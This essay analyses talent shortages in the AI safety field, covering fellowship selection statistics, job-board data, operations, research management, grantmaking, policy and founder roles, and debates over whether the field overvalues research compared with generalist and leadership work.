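The graduate thought it reasonable to expect that someone at the 94th percentile in research, who would narrowly miss a fellowship, might be at the 99th in government or advocacy work. The last row shows that this would be uncommon. If those skills correlate with research at 0.3, only about 3 in 100 people at the 94th percentile in research will reach the 99th in the other skill, compared with 1 in 100 applicants in general.

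The third row supports the graduate. Among 1,000 applicants, ten are in the top 1% for management. With a correlation of 0.3, the 50 people the fellowship admits include about two of those ten. The other eight are among the 950 it rejects, and they are hard to find there because fewer than one in 100 of the rejected applicants is that good. An employer who wanted them would need to test management skill directly, because inviting the people who came closest to a research place would miss most of them.

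Real selection is less precise than this. MATS applications only partly predicted mentors' later evaluations, and Żurek notes that even the best assessments of candidates only moderately predict job performance. If a fellowship's score had a correlation of 0.5 with research skill, the 5% with the highest scores would average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean in research skill instead of 2.06. If research skill in turn had a correlation of 0.3 with management skill, and the score were related to management skill only through research skill, they would average 0.31 standard deviations above the mean in management skill, or about the 62nd percentile.

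Organisations can, however, choose which former fellows to hire as managers. Suppose the fellowship selects perfectly, the correlation is 0.3, and an employer can identify the best manager among ten former fellows. That person would, on average, be about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, around the 98th percentile. The best of ten ordinary applicants would be around the 94th. Recruiting managers from among researchers could therefore work well if employers can recognise management skill and the researchers who have it are willing to stop doing research.

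A fellowship could estimate the correlation between research and management skill by giving a random sample of its applicants both the usual research test and a management exercise, such as planning a project for a team that has fallen behind. The sample would have to include people the fellowship was going to reject. Those it admitted would all be good at research, so the two skills would seem less closely related among them than they are among all applicants.

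## Which functions lack people, and how good is the evidence?

Employers in AI safety have the most trouble finding experienced people. They name heads of operations, research managers, grantmakers and people who have worked in government, as well as senior researchers who can supervise others. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with employers and from job advertisements, and several of the people who collected it run programmes that train candidates for the same jobs.

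### What employers advertise

Żurek reviewed others' published work on hiring and analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Each posting has one or more tags for the main skills it requires, and she counted the tags.

| Skill | All 3,654 postings | 645 postings at AI companies | 349 leadership postings |
|---|---|---|---|
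| Research | 43% | 37.1% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 14% | 33.8% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 6.5% | 35.5% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | Not given | 52.4% |

The operations figures are probably too high because the board also tagged strategy jobs as operations until mid-2024. A rough correction lowers the 19.2% to about 15%.

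Nearly half of the AI companies' postings are tagged information security, compared with only about 12% of everyone else's. A 2023 survey also points to a need for security specialists. Justen, Base and Li, who were organising a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, asked 54 AI safety experts which groups they most wanted the field to reach. Security experts came top, but only 19 people replied, and they answered quickly. Żurek found very few programmes that train people for security work.

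Only 30 of the 349 leadership postings had the research tag, but this doesn't quite support Żurek's conclusion that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong approach. She identified leadership jobs by words in the title such as "Chief", "Head" and "Director", so a head of operations counts as a leader, and that job needs operations skills. The tags cover only the main skills, and she warns that many of these jobs may still require some technical knowledge. She also expects that many senior jobs are never posted on the board.

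If Kairos and Constellation's estimates are right, 87 to 89% of this year's fellows are in research programmes, while only 43% of postings have the research tag. This gap doesn't show that the field trains twice as many researchers as it needs, because each fellow is counted in only one kind of programme, while a posting can have several tags. Nearly half of the policy postings also had the research tag, which is given to jobs that require research skills, even though their main product may not be research.

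The postings also include senior jobs that a recent fellow couldn't get. They cover three years rather than one, and a single advertisement may recruit five people. Former research fellows could also do some of the jobs not tagged as research, such as software engineering. A fairer comparison would use the number of this year's junior jobs that a research fellowship prepares people for, but nobody seems to have published that figure.

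Job postings show what employers want but not how hard it is to find, because an employer who fills a job in a week and one who searches for a year each add one posting to the total.

### Hundreds of applicants, few of them qualified

The best-known claim about unfilled jobs comes from Kairos and Constellation, who say that non-research postings often attract hundreds of applications but no more than five from qualified people. "Qualified" here means strongly committed to the mission, knowledgeable about AI safety and generally competent.

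They based this on their own hiring and on anecdotes from organisations they know. They don't say how many postings they had in mind or how employers decided who qualified. The claim may still be true, but it is an impression from people who were announcing a programme, the Generator Residency, to fill the gap.

Two people who were trying to move into AI safety as generalists approached about 20 organisations to gather other employers' views. By April 2026, they had completed seven interviews and received one written response, mostly from groups working on field-building and governance. Several participants said open hiring rounds had not worked for generalist jobs. Some had received few applications, rather than hundreds of bad ones. One participant, who matches candidates with employers, said about half of the jobs they filled in a year were close to operations.

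But someone at a small, established research organisation said that finding generalists wasn't among its main problems. A contact had resolved its latest difficulty in operations by recommending someone. A well-connected organisation could easily have this experience even if there were a shortage across the field.

The same two interviewers then spoke to seven more people on the employers' side and 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job running special projects. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance, four times the upper figure from Kairos and Constellation.

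Both could be right if they were counting at different stages. Another organisation found that applicants with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate whose background was a less obvious match did very well. If 20 people look good on paper and five pass the trial, one employer might report 20 qualified candidates and another might report five. An employer who looks only for familiar experience could also report a shortage while rejecting people who would have passed.

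These interviews have their own bias. The interviewers say their experience made them likely to see a gap, and most of the 18 professionals got in touch after reading about the first round. People with a frustrating story had more reason to get in touch than people who had found a job easily.

### Operations

Operations seems to be short of experienced people. Participants in the first round of interviews described many motivated beginners but few people with years of experience running organisations. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek draws the same conclusion from unpublished data and interviews. Employers want a head of operations or chief of staff who is both experienced and committed to reducing AI risk, but they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people without that commitment.

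A vacancy at this level can also hold back research. If nobody can run recruitment or set up the systems that a larger staff needs, an institute may be unable to take on more researchers even if it has the money.

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) supports this. 80,000 Hours asked 38 people who run leading organisations which candidates were hardest to find. The answers included good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. However, the results appeared in a short newsletter without counts, so readers can't tell how many of the 38 gave each answer.

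Accountants and lawyers aren't on that list, which fits the view that employers can hire them from outside the field. Advertised demand for them is also low. Finance and legal skills were each tagged in about 1.2% of the job board's postings, or a little over 40 each in three years.

Some organisations may lack systems as much as staff. One person described joining a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it made decisions, so they had to work out its history by asking a chain of former employees. A new operations manager who didn't write things down would help the organisation only until they left.

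### Research managers and senior researchers

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* calls research management a substantial bottleneck and says that people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves rather than manage other people's. Prestige could explain this, but so could a simple preference for the work. The article relies mainly on Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS. Kidd knows this job market well, but he also needs to recruit research managers himself.

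Employers disagree about what a research manager must know. In the first round of interviews, one participant thought a strong project manager without a research background would struggle, while another thought an experienced manager could learn enough in weeks. The first employer will see a much greater shortage than the second, even if the same people apply to both.

Senior researchers are scarce too. In a report for MATS Research, John Teichman found that organisations lack people to supervise beginners. The report is based on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025.

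Suppose a lab has three senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. It can take only nine juniors, even if 90 good ones apply and a donor offers to pay for them all. A research manager who took over some of the weekly meetings might let each senior researcher supervise four, which would make room for three more. Hiring a fourth senior researcher would have the same effect. So either hire could ease a shortage of supervision, and only junior researchers are plentiful.

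One person who hires researchers made a similar point in an online discussion. They knew of tens or hundreds of people they would be keen to hire to do research, but far fewer who could develop a strategy for a research area and carry it out independently.

Employers also told Teichman that AI was making experience more valuable. Senior engineers notice when an AI system writes badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Some large organisations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on staff numbers, so a lack of supervisors didn't explain every unfilled place.

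Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and few of the interviews were about governance. It updates Kidd's earlier report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which drew on 31 interviews from early 2024. When a reader asked how well the earlier predictions had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked. MATS uses these interviews to plan its own training, so it has a reason to get them right, but as a research fellowship, it may be more likely to notice shortages close to research.

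### Leaders and founders

The highest score for leadership comes from Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism which skills would be most valuable to recruit over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Management, government expertise and media experience also scored well. Many technical skills scored lower, and philosophical training scored lowest, at 3.0.

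The question was about effective altruism as a whole, including global health and animal welfare, so it may not reflect what AI safety needs. It was also about what was valuable, not what was hard to find. The organisers had chosen attendees partly for their role in decisions about the movement's public image and funding. Attendees had 30 minutes for a long survey, and two later wrote that they had felt rushed.

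For AI safety itself, Żurek found no systematic evidence of a shortage of leaders, though she had heard of a few organisations that spent a long time searching for one. She also points out that such a shortage is easy to miss, because when a leader leaves, a researcher may take over and the vacancy disappears. In one example from the interviews with employers, researchers had become managers out of a sense of duty and were learning to manage people from courses and AI tools.

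There is even less evidence about founders. 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation all say that the field needs more of them, but Żurek didn't know of any incubator that had published information about a lack of promising applicants. She guesses that at most a few tens of AI safety organisations start each year. That number alone can't show whether the field lacks founders or the money and support that more founders would need.

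### Communications

The evidence for a shortage of communicators is weak. Kairos and Constellation list them among the hardest people to hire, and 80,000 Hours groups them with founders and field-builders, but none of them gives figures. Media skills scored well in the 2024 survey, though the organisers had invited some attendees because of their work in communications or fundraising.

Among the job postings Żurek examined, 21% of those at non-governmental organisations were tagged for outreach skills, compared with about 5% elsewhere. These figures may miss some communications work because employers combine it with other duties. A few of the experienced professionals said that the field hadn't recognised jobs such as strategic communications as separate occupations. A specialist searching for the usual job title might therefore never find the vacancy.

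### Grantmaking

In March 2026, Julian Hazell estimated that there are 30 to 60 full-time AI safety grantmakers worldwide. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and others in similar positions raises his estimate to 70 to 90. He expects the total they give away to pass $1 billion in 2026, which would be roughly $17 million to $33 million per full-time grantmaker.

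While Hazell worked at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough fail or wait too long because nobody had time to examine them. Muehlhauser (2026) writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the funder also routinely hires fewer people per round than it planned. When a strong candidate declines an offer, the funder often ends up with one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly weaker one. In May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

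This evidence is better than the evidence for most other functions, because it concerns specific jobs that an employer tried and failed to fill. But it is one employer's account, and it comes from a recruitment appeal. One reader suspected that Coefficient Giving had extended the deadline to reject a more impressive number of people, but gave no evidence. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also says that much of the new money could take years to give away because there are too few grantmakers. It isn't independent confirmation, because it includes interviews with Coefficient Giving's staff, and Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder.

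Scott Alexander, a writer who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker, doubted parts of this account. Hazell had once told him that grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Alexander thought appeals for applicants should say so, because otherwise thousands of capable people would waste time applying. Muehlhauser replied that general grantmaking jobs often suit people who have just left university, and named four people on his team who had started around that stage. But the funder, like research organizations, can take on only so many beginners before it needs more experienced managers.

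Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two and distributes millions of dollars on their advice. He couldn't see why, if that works, Coefficient Giving needed so many full-time specialists. Muehlhauser answered that new staff would spend much of their time finding gaps, designing projects and recruiting founders to run them, which takes far more work per dollar than judging applications.

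Another reader thought grantmakers seemed to have a light load. With about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker would be responsible for 28 people, many of whom work for companies or governments and need no grants. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the more relevant number was how many people *could* work in AI safety if someone funded them, which nobody knows.

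The size of the shortage also depends on how carefully funders investigate each grant. If each one took half as long, the same staff could make twice as many, though probably with more mistakes. One reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't relax its standards instead of hiring. Hazell's impression was that funders had already become less demanding over the past year.

Hazell is one of the few people to connect a shortage directly with prestige. He says one drawback of grantmaking is that the work is mostly invisible, whereas researchers produce something that others can judge and credit them for. He adds that grantmakers get some status because people know they have influence. He took his own grantmaking job because he needed an income, liked the idea of working with people there and had no other offer in AI safety.

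### Advocacy and policy

The critic who thought that advocates should outnumber researchers in US AI governance worked for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The critic counted both groups by going through the websites of relevant organisations, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorting people by job title. Fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, and people in government relations or communications counted as advocates. Managers and support staff were divided according to the work they supported. The totals were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one.

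The critic counted fewer researchers by leaving out professors without a link to a policy or advocacy group, all 22 staff at the research organisation Epoch AI, and researchers in Britain whose work might apply to the US. But the critic also left out the ten people at their own organisation. If all ten were advocates, adding them would reduce the ratio to 3.1.

Researchers may also do some advocacy, for example by presenting their findings to officials. The critic assumed that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on this and was half as effective per hour as a professional advocate. That gives about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, or 2.8 to one. The ratio therefore stays near three to one under various assumptions, provided the critic sorted people correctly. That is difficult to check, because the critic made snap judgements about who worked on AI governance and kept the list private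 to avoid exposing organisations that prefer a low profile.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show that advocacy jobs are going unfilled. Most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund the Center for AI Policy, and the critic expected all its staff to need jobs in other fields soon. If experienced advocates are losing their jobs, the immediate problem is a lack of money, not people. An Anthropic employee made a similar point in another discussion, writing that research charities had plenty of money while lobbying groups were still short of it.

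For policy work more broadly, employers do report missing skills. People told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, for example which agencies exist or how regulations are made. They wanted candidates who had worked in government, because much of this knowledge is hard to get from reading. The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours also found policy experience scarce, but thought one to three years of it was enough. Żurek is less sure about policy than about any other area, because policy organisations publish almost nothing about who they need.

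### Why jobs stay open

An employer can receive hundreds of applications and still find almost nobody suitable, because each requirement rules out many of the people who met the previous ones. Suppose that 300 people apply to be head of operations. If a tenth have enough experience, a fifth of those know the field, and half of those can live in the right city, three people are left. Without the requirement to know the field, 15 would be left.

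Real applicants may be even less likely to meet all the requirements. Someone who has managed a company for 15 years has probably had little reason to learn about AI safety, and many people who know the field well are too young to have that much management experience.

Employers also weigh commitment differently. Some of those interviewed put it first, because they can teach a new employee about the field but can't make them care. Others think anyone willing to accept the pay and uncertain prospects has already shown enough commitment, so they look mainly at skill. Some employers may mistake a lack of knowledge for a lack of commitment. A civil servant who worries about AI but has never heard the field's vocabulary could seem indifferent in an interview.

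People also disagree about how long it takes to learn about the field. Several employers thought that an experienced professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks. A person who had run AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, a small field-building group, was sceptical, and suspected that people who believe this have low standards. Several of the leaders who answered 80,000 Hours were closer to the employers' view, saying that outside technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for a talented person or someone with one to three years of relevant experience.

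Many organisations hire through people they know. All but one of the participants in the first round of interviews said or implied that this was the most common way to fill a job. MATS Research found the same preference in research hiring. It explains that an organisation with little time for supervision can't risk a bad hire, and that a trusted colleague who has worked with a candidate knows more about them than a CV can show.

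AI has made it harder for employers to judge applicants they don't know. Some applicants now submit CVs that match the advertisement suspiciously well, and one recruiter had spoken to people who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs. This gives employers more reason to rely on recommendations, which help well-connected organisations fill jobs but do little for good candidates whom nobody in the field knows.

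Location and citizenship also rule people out. US policy jobs are mostly in Washington and European ones in Brussels, and some government posts require a particular citizenship or a security clearance. That could explain why European citizens who know about AI were on 80,000 Hours' list. In-person work trials that last several days are hard for anyone who needs a visa or already has a job.

Pay also matters, especially for people with families. At least three of the experienced professionals had left well-paid jobs to attempt the move. Three said they could afford it but knew others who couldn't. No one has measured how many suitable people never apply because the salary is too low, and employers' accounts of who applied would not include them.

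Finally, some organisations would rather leave a job empty than risk choosing the wrong person. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Respondents to Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey valued filling a typical senior job at $1.45 million on average, and getting their first choice over their second at about $455,000. By those figures, leaving the job empty when the second choice is available costs almost $1 million. The respondents found these questions very hard, so the amounts aren't reliable, but they clearly thought a typical runner-up was much better than nobody.

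### Do employers search too narrowly?

Some critics, including the reader who pointed Żurek to the environmental and labour movements, think employers create much of the shortage themselves. Another critic, responding to the first round of interviews, saw a strong preference for insiders as typical of a young community and suggested asking established industries how they had solved their hiring problems. This critic also wondered whether the jobs were attractive enough, since they demand full commitment to the cause but depend on donations that could stop.

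A reader who had worked in financial and professional services blamed a lack of expertise in recruitment. In their view, the staff who run hiring in AI safety often do it on top of another job and don't have a clear idea of what a good candidate looks like, so they become cautious and choose people they know. The reader wrote that employers in regulated finance accept occasional bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving jobs open.

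The interviews partly support these critics. Five people on the employers' side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended, rather than professional competence. Three organisations struggled to judge experience from outside the field. For example, a panel might reject an excellent hospital administrator because none of its members knows how hard that job is.

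Some experienced people also seem to want to move into AI safety. The organiser of a career bootcamp was surprised to read that employers lacked senior professionals, because relatively large numbers of them were attending the bootcamp and many were interested in AI safety, and asked to be introduced to the employers. Of the 18 professionals interviewed, seven no longer felt able to keep trying, and five had put their effort into their own projects. But the interviewers didn't test their skills, so some may have been unsuitable for the jobs they wanted.

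Hiring from outside the field has worked at least once. One organisation chose a senior professional with no AI safety experience to manage its relations with other institutions. The new employee learned what they needed in weeks and, according to the organisation, made the organisation much more effective. Employers are more likely to mention a success like this than to mention an outsider who left after three months.

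The former head of AI Safety Australia and New Zealand defended a narrower search on the grounds that an accountant from outside the field may be a poor choice for later promotion to a job that involves strategy. The organisation must either limit that person's prospects, which could cause resentment, or hire someone from the start who understands and shares its aims. This is a good reason to be selective about someone who might one day choose which research to support, but a much weaker reason to leave a finance job empty.

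## Is the field wrong to favour research?

Critics of the preference for research usually claim that other jobs are hard to fill, that an extra person in one of them would do more good than an extra researcher, and that the people who do these jobs deserve more respect. Each claim could be true without the others. An institute might search for a year for a finance director who has also worked in AI policy, give up, and lose very little. A hospital that badly needs nurses can raise their pay without anyone admiring nurses more.

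Employers' accounts support the first claim, at least for experienced managers and for grantmakers. Kairos and Constellation go little further in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*. They deliberately avoid a strong claim about whether generalists do more good than researchers, and say only that a lack of generalists is what currently holds the field back. Asya Bergal makes the second claim openly in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. She thinks many people now joining organisations such as Apollo, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could start or help lead a field-building organisation, and would do more good there. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, makes all three claims.

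### Kidd's case for founders

Kidd published *AI safety undervalues founders* in November 2025. He called it "a lot of hot takes" with less evidence than he would like, declared a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, and listed ChatGPT as a co-author.

Kidd's "status gradient" is a set of incentives that favour research. Researchers tend to get more respect, more pay, and better access to advisers and to the offices where influential people work. An ambitious newcomer therefore does best by becoming a researcher, and some people who would have made good founders leave the field. Kidd partly blames the academics and programmers who started effective altruism and the rationalist movement, a community devoted to better reasoning. He says rationalists admire "wizard power", such as making an original discovery, more than "king power", such as raising an army of researchers.

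Kidd thinks founders are so useful because someone who starts a training programme may add the output of dozens of people, while a researcher adds only one person's. Applications to be a MATS fellow are growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications to be a mentor by a factor of 2.2 (the first version of the essay put the second figure at 1.5). The number of working researchers is growing by a factor of only 1.25 a year. He concludes that the field needs more founders and training programmes if it is to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years.

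At 1.25 times a year, the field would grow about sixfold in eight years. Tenfold growth over the same period would require a rate of about 1.33, and hundredfold growth about 1.78. So the current rate isn't far below what the tenfold target requires, and the argument for far more founders depends on the hundredfold target.

80,000 Hours illustrates the multiplier with BlueDot, whose seven staff have taught more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people only about 10% more likely to join the field, they added the equivalent of almost 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, but at 1% the courses would still account for almost ten careers, more than the seven staff could have had themselves. The comparison also assumes that the recruits are about as good at direct work as the staff would have been. Bergal says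 the multiplier argument depends on how good the recruits are at direct work and how good the recruiter would be.

### Who should start organisations?

In the discussion of Kidd's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed that more people should start organisations but thought Kidd's arguments were weak. He wrote that the best organisations came from people who also wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problem while running them, although he didn't think even this was a great predictor. A company that makes something useless loses its customers, but an AI safety non-profit can carry on for years if a funder likes it, so its leader needs another way to notice mistakes. Habryka thinks noticing them requires engaging with the field's central problems.

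Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, generally recommends getting some experience in the field before founding an organisation. A junior researcher can defer to a mentor, but a founder has to make difficult judgements alone and may never find out which were wrong. He struggled to think of a successful organisation that didn't have at least one highly experienced co-founder.

Kidd accepted that strong researchers should found research organisations, but he thought people learn to be founders mostly by doing it. He pointed out that Nanda had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him. Kidd also argued that founders of advocacy and field-building organisations don't need research skills. His examples of good field-building founders had all done field-building before, for instance by running a university group, which suggests that experience matters but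 needn't be in research.

*There should be more AI safety orgs*, an earlier argument for new organisations, concedes that people should normally join an existing one, where they can get mentorship, but argues that AI safety's circumstances aren't normal.

Another reader of Kidd's essay worried that his advice to founders, such as joining an incubator and asking for feedback on a pitch, would produce a fifth company testing AI models when the field needed something nobody had thought of. Kidd replied that only three or four organisations of a decent size do that testing, and that they can't cover every danger from every model. He also thought feedback on pitches could reveal what everyone else had missed.

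### Would faster growth help?

Habryka doubted that growth required founders, since large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can hire many more people. He also doubted that growth would help. Kidd had written that the field could attract more people and still keep standards high by selecting strictly. Habryka replied that rejected people often feel entitled to a place and learn to imitate what selectors look for, which makes good candidates harder to recognise.

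Kidd said he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants, and that MATS had raised its standards with every cohort. Habryka thought the opposite was obvious, and claimed that half of recent fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd denied this and pointed to rising test scores and mentor ratings. One fellow who had been in the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had fallen slightly, because some people in the eighth seemed never to have thought about the danger, though most were very concerned. But the same fellow said the fourth had included more very incompetent people.

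Part of this dispute is about what counts as quality. Kidd agreed that more of MATS's mentors now wanted people who could do machine-learning research, and fewer wanted people with a good grasp of strategy. He considered this an improvement, but Habryka did not. The falling acceptance rate doesn't show which of them is right, because it would fall whether the extra applicants were better researchers or better imitators.

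Rapid growth could cause problems even if every newcomer were honest. Another commenter argued that newcomers learn a field's knowledge from the people already in it, and that this breaks down when they arrive too quickly. Selection at the later stages wouldn't fully help, because people also need good peers in their local groups before they apply. Kidd expects the field to do more good overall even if the average quality of its researchers falls.

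### Harm from new organisations

Work that brings more people into the field can also do harm. Someone who helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, to recruit between 2018 and 2020 said their most obvious effect on anyone was on a workshop participant who had seemed uninterested in AI safety. The participant decided to work on it, but a few months later took a job at OpenAI making AI more capable. The recruiter guessed that the workshops had still done more good than harm.

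Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS's former fellows work on advancing AI at the leading AI companies. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a MATS staff member said that eight former fellows have safety jobs for every one whose job advances AI. If 80% have safety jobs, then 10% are advancing AI, so the 2% presumably leaves out people at other companies.

One reader there argued that even a much worse ratio could be acceptable. Suppose 10,000 people are advancing AI and 1,000 are making it safer. If a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. But this assumes that the ratio is what matters, and someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast will worry about the 500 extra people advancing it.

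A commenter called Cleo thought founders should be cautious because they might do harm. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of ten start-ups. If nine fail and one makes a profit of $20 million, the investor gains $11 million overall, because each failure can lose at most $1 million. In AI safety, one of the nine might do as much harm as the successful one does good, and the ten together would then make things worse.

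Kidd thought few new organisations could do much damage, because so many people and so much money are already advancing AI. His exceptions were a new company building leading models and a badly behaved advocacy group. Habryka expected a more ordinary failure, in which inexperienced founders build training exercises for AI models, describe them as safety work, and sell them to the big companies. He guessed that this would do more harm than good. Kidd knew of two such start-ups, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more of these start-ups would appear within a year or two.

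### The next researcher and the next generalist

Research could be the most important work in AI safety even if the next person to join the field would do more good outside research. On a bridge project, the first engineer may matter more than anyone else, but the twentieth matters less than a first project manager. Kairos and Constellation believe AI safety has reached that stage. They think additional researchers now contribute less than they used to, especially those outside the top 10%.

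They offer no measurements, and the argument is hard to apply because nobody can reliably pick out the top tenth beforehand. Applications to MATS predicted only part of the variation in mentors' later evaluations. To find the top 200 of 2,000 research fellows, the field may have to train most of the other 1,800. The argument is more convincing as advice to people who have done a year or two of research and know roughly how good they are.

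Their second reason is that the field has more good ideas than it can put into practice. If researchers had a reliable way to detect when an AI system is hiding what it does, but no company used it, persuading two companies to adopt it would probably achieve more than writing another paper on it. This argument depends on the ideas being good. By contrast, Luke Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving favoured research early on because nobody yet knew which measures would help. Both views could be right about different ideas. Companies could adopt a well-tested monitoring method now, while a licensing law might need several more years of study.

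### Will AI take over research first?

Kairos and Constellation also think it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other work. 80,000 Hours says the social and entrepreneurial skills people develop in field-building are hard to automate. If they are right, a student who spends three years learning to run experiments may finish just as the skill loses its value.

One reader of Bergal's March 2026 essay guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The reader would therefore already put less effort into recruiting beginners. Others replied that beginners get better tools too, and that people don't need five years of research before they can contribute. Bergal has often seen people do useful work within a year of getting involved.

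The employers MATS Research interviewed expected a narrower change, mainly affecting juniors who do routine technical work. Kidd likewise expects AI to replace or supplement "iterators", the researchers who run one experiment after another. He thinks people who develop new theories may become more useful, because AI agents will make their ideas easier to test. In both forecasts, some research jobs are much more exposed to AI than others.

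AI is also taking over some non-research work, such as screening applications to MATS. The reader who made the gloomy guess about beginners thought an AI could also replace someone who managed a group of AI agents but knew little about AI safety.

Automation also weakens one of the main arguments for field-building, that it multiplies the number of people doing the work. If AI can soon do most research, the field won't need many more junior researchers, and a programme that trains 100 of them will be less valuable. Programmes for advocates or communicators would lose much less of their value, as the reader agreed.

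### The case for research

Nobody yet knows how to make sure that AI systems far more capable than people will do what people want. One participant in the discussion of Bergal's essay worried that methods for getting today's systems to behave well might not work on such systems. If so, excellent managers and a much larger field would not be enough without a new discovery.

Another participant, replying to a similar point, said that very little of the good people do in AI safety comes from their research. In this person's view, most comes from helping others understand the situation, and an extra technical researcher is unlikely to make a big difference. People who disagree this much about what would prevent a catastrophe will also disagree about which jobs matter, regardless of which jobs are vacant.

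The case for research also depends on a few exceptional people. If the best researcher achieves as much as 20 ordinary ones, the field should care a lot about attracting that person. One commenter on Kidd's essay suspected that such people prefer a field where most colleagues are very good to one that is merely large. That is a reason for small, selective research groups, but the exceptional person still has to hear about the field from someone. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, told Bergal that he couldn't say whether Redwood, by doing research, or MATS, by training researchers, had produced more good technical work. He thought MATS was at least competitive, and that anyone who had advised against joining it early on had been wrong.

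Some managers need to understand research as well. 80,000 Hours considers technical knowledge especially important for research managers and people who design courses. In reply to Kidd, Shlegeris said it makes sense for the leaders of many safety organisations to spend a lot of time on research, because it is their organisations' main product. This is a good reason for future research managers to do some research first, but the field can only get managers with research experience if some researchers change jobs.

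### Manager or researcher?

Suppose eight researchers each produce one unit of useful work a year, and a good manager would raise their output by 10%, adding 0.8 of a unit. Someone who could either take this job or join as a ninth researcher would contribute more as the manager, unless they would produce at least 0.8 of a unit a year as a researcher.

The 10% is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. The manager has to raise the team's output by 6.25% to match the person who adds 0.5, and by 12.5% to match the one who adds 1.0. Exceptional researchers also affect the result. If one of the eight produces ten units, the team produces 17, and a 10% improvement adds 1.7. But if that researcher works just as well without a manager, only the other seven improve, and the manager adds 0.7.

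If a person doesn't take a job, the employer will often hire someone else. The person's contribution is then the difference between what they would add and what the next-best candidate would add. The argument so far does not account for this, because it is based on each job staying empty unless the person takes it.

| Person and job | Would add | Next-best candidate would add | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
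| Weaker researcher, as manager | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Weaker researcher, as researcher | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Stronger researcher, as manager | 0.8 | 0 (nobody suitable) | 0.8 |
| Stronger researcher, as researcher | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both answers are now reversed. The weaker researcher should do research, because their replacement as a researcher would be much worse, while another manager would be nearly as good. The stronger researcher should manage, because nobody else would fill the management job, while someone almost as good could do the research.

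This is how a shortage can make a job more valuable. A job that attracts hundreds of applicants but only one suitable person resembles the third row. But if the employer has overlooked good candidates, as some critics suspect, the job resembles the first row.

What the runner-up does next also matters. If the weaker researcher does research, the two jobs produce 0.5 plus 0.64, or 1.14 units. If they manage instead, the jobs produce 0.8 plus 0.2, or 1.0. But suppose that, if turned down, the runner-up for the management job would find other work in AI safety worth 0.4, while the runner-up for the research job would leave the field. Managing then produces 1.4 units in total and is the better choice again. Few people choosing a job could estimate all of these numbers, so it is unsurprising that well-informed people give newcomers opposite advice.

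All of this also assumes that the team's work is useful, since a manager who makes eight people 10% more productive at useless work adds nothing. One of Kidd's critics, Jeremy, thinks people often drift from the real problem to an easier one that doesn't matter, and that MATS has made this mistake with many of its mentors.

### Do the other jobs deserve more respect?

A field-builder who replied to Kidd described a double standard in which the community is happy for people to do research out of interest or for status, but expects anyone who builds an organisation to be committed enough to manage without either. The field-builder knew quite a few capable people who had left effective altruism or AI safety, partly because of how people treated "operations" staff.

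If that is common, more respect might keep some of them, but it could also attract people who mainly want the respect. One commenter distrusted founders who set out to lead large numbers of researchers, and had more confidence in "reluctant founders", researchers who see work that needs doing and build a team because they can't do it alone. Kidd's proposals, such as more podcast interviews with founders, seemed unlikely to attract reluctant founders.

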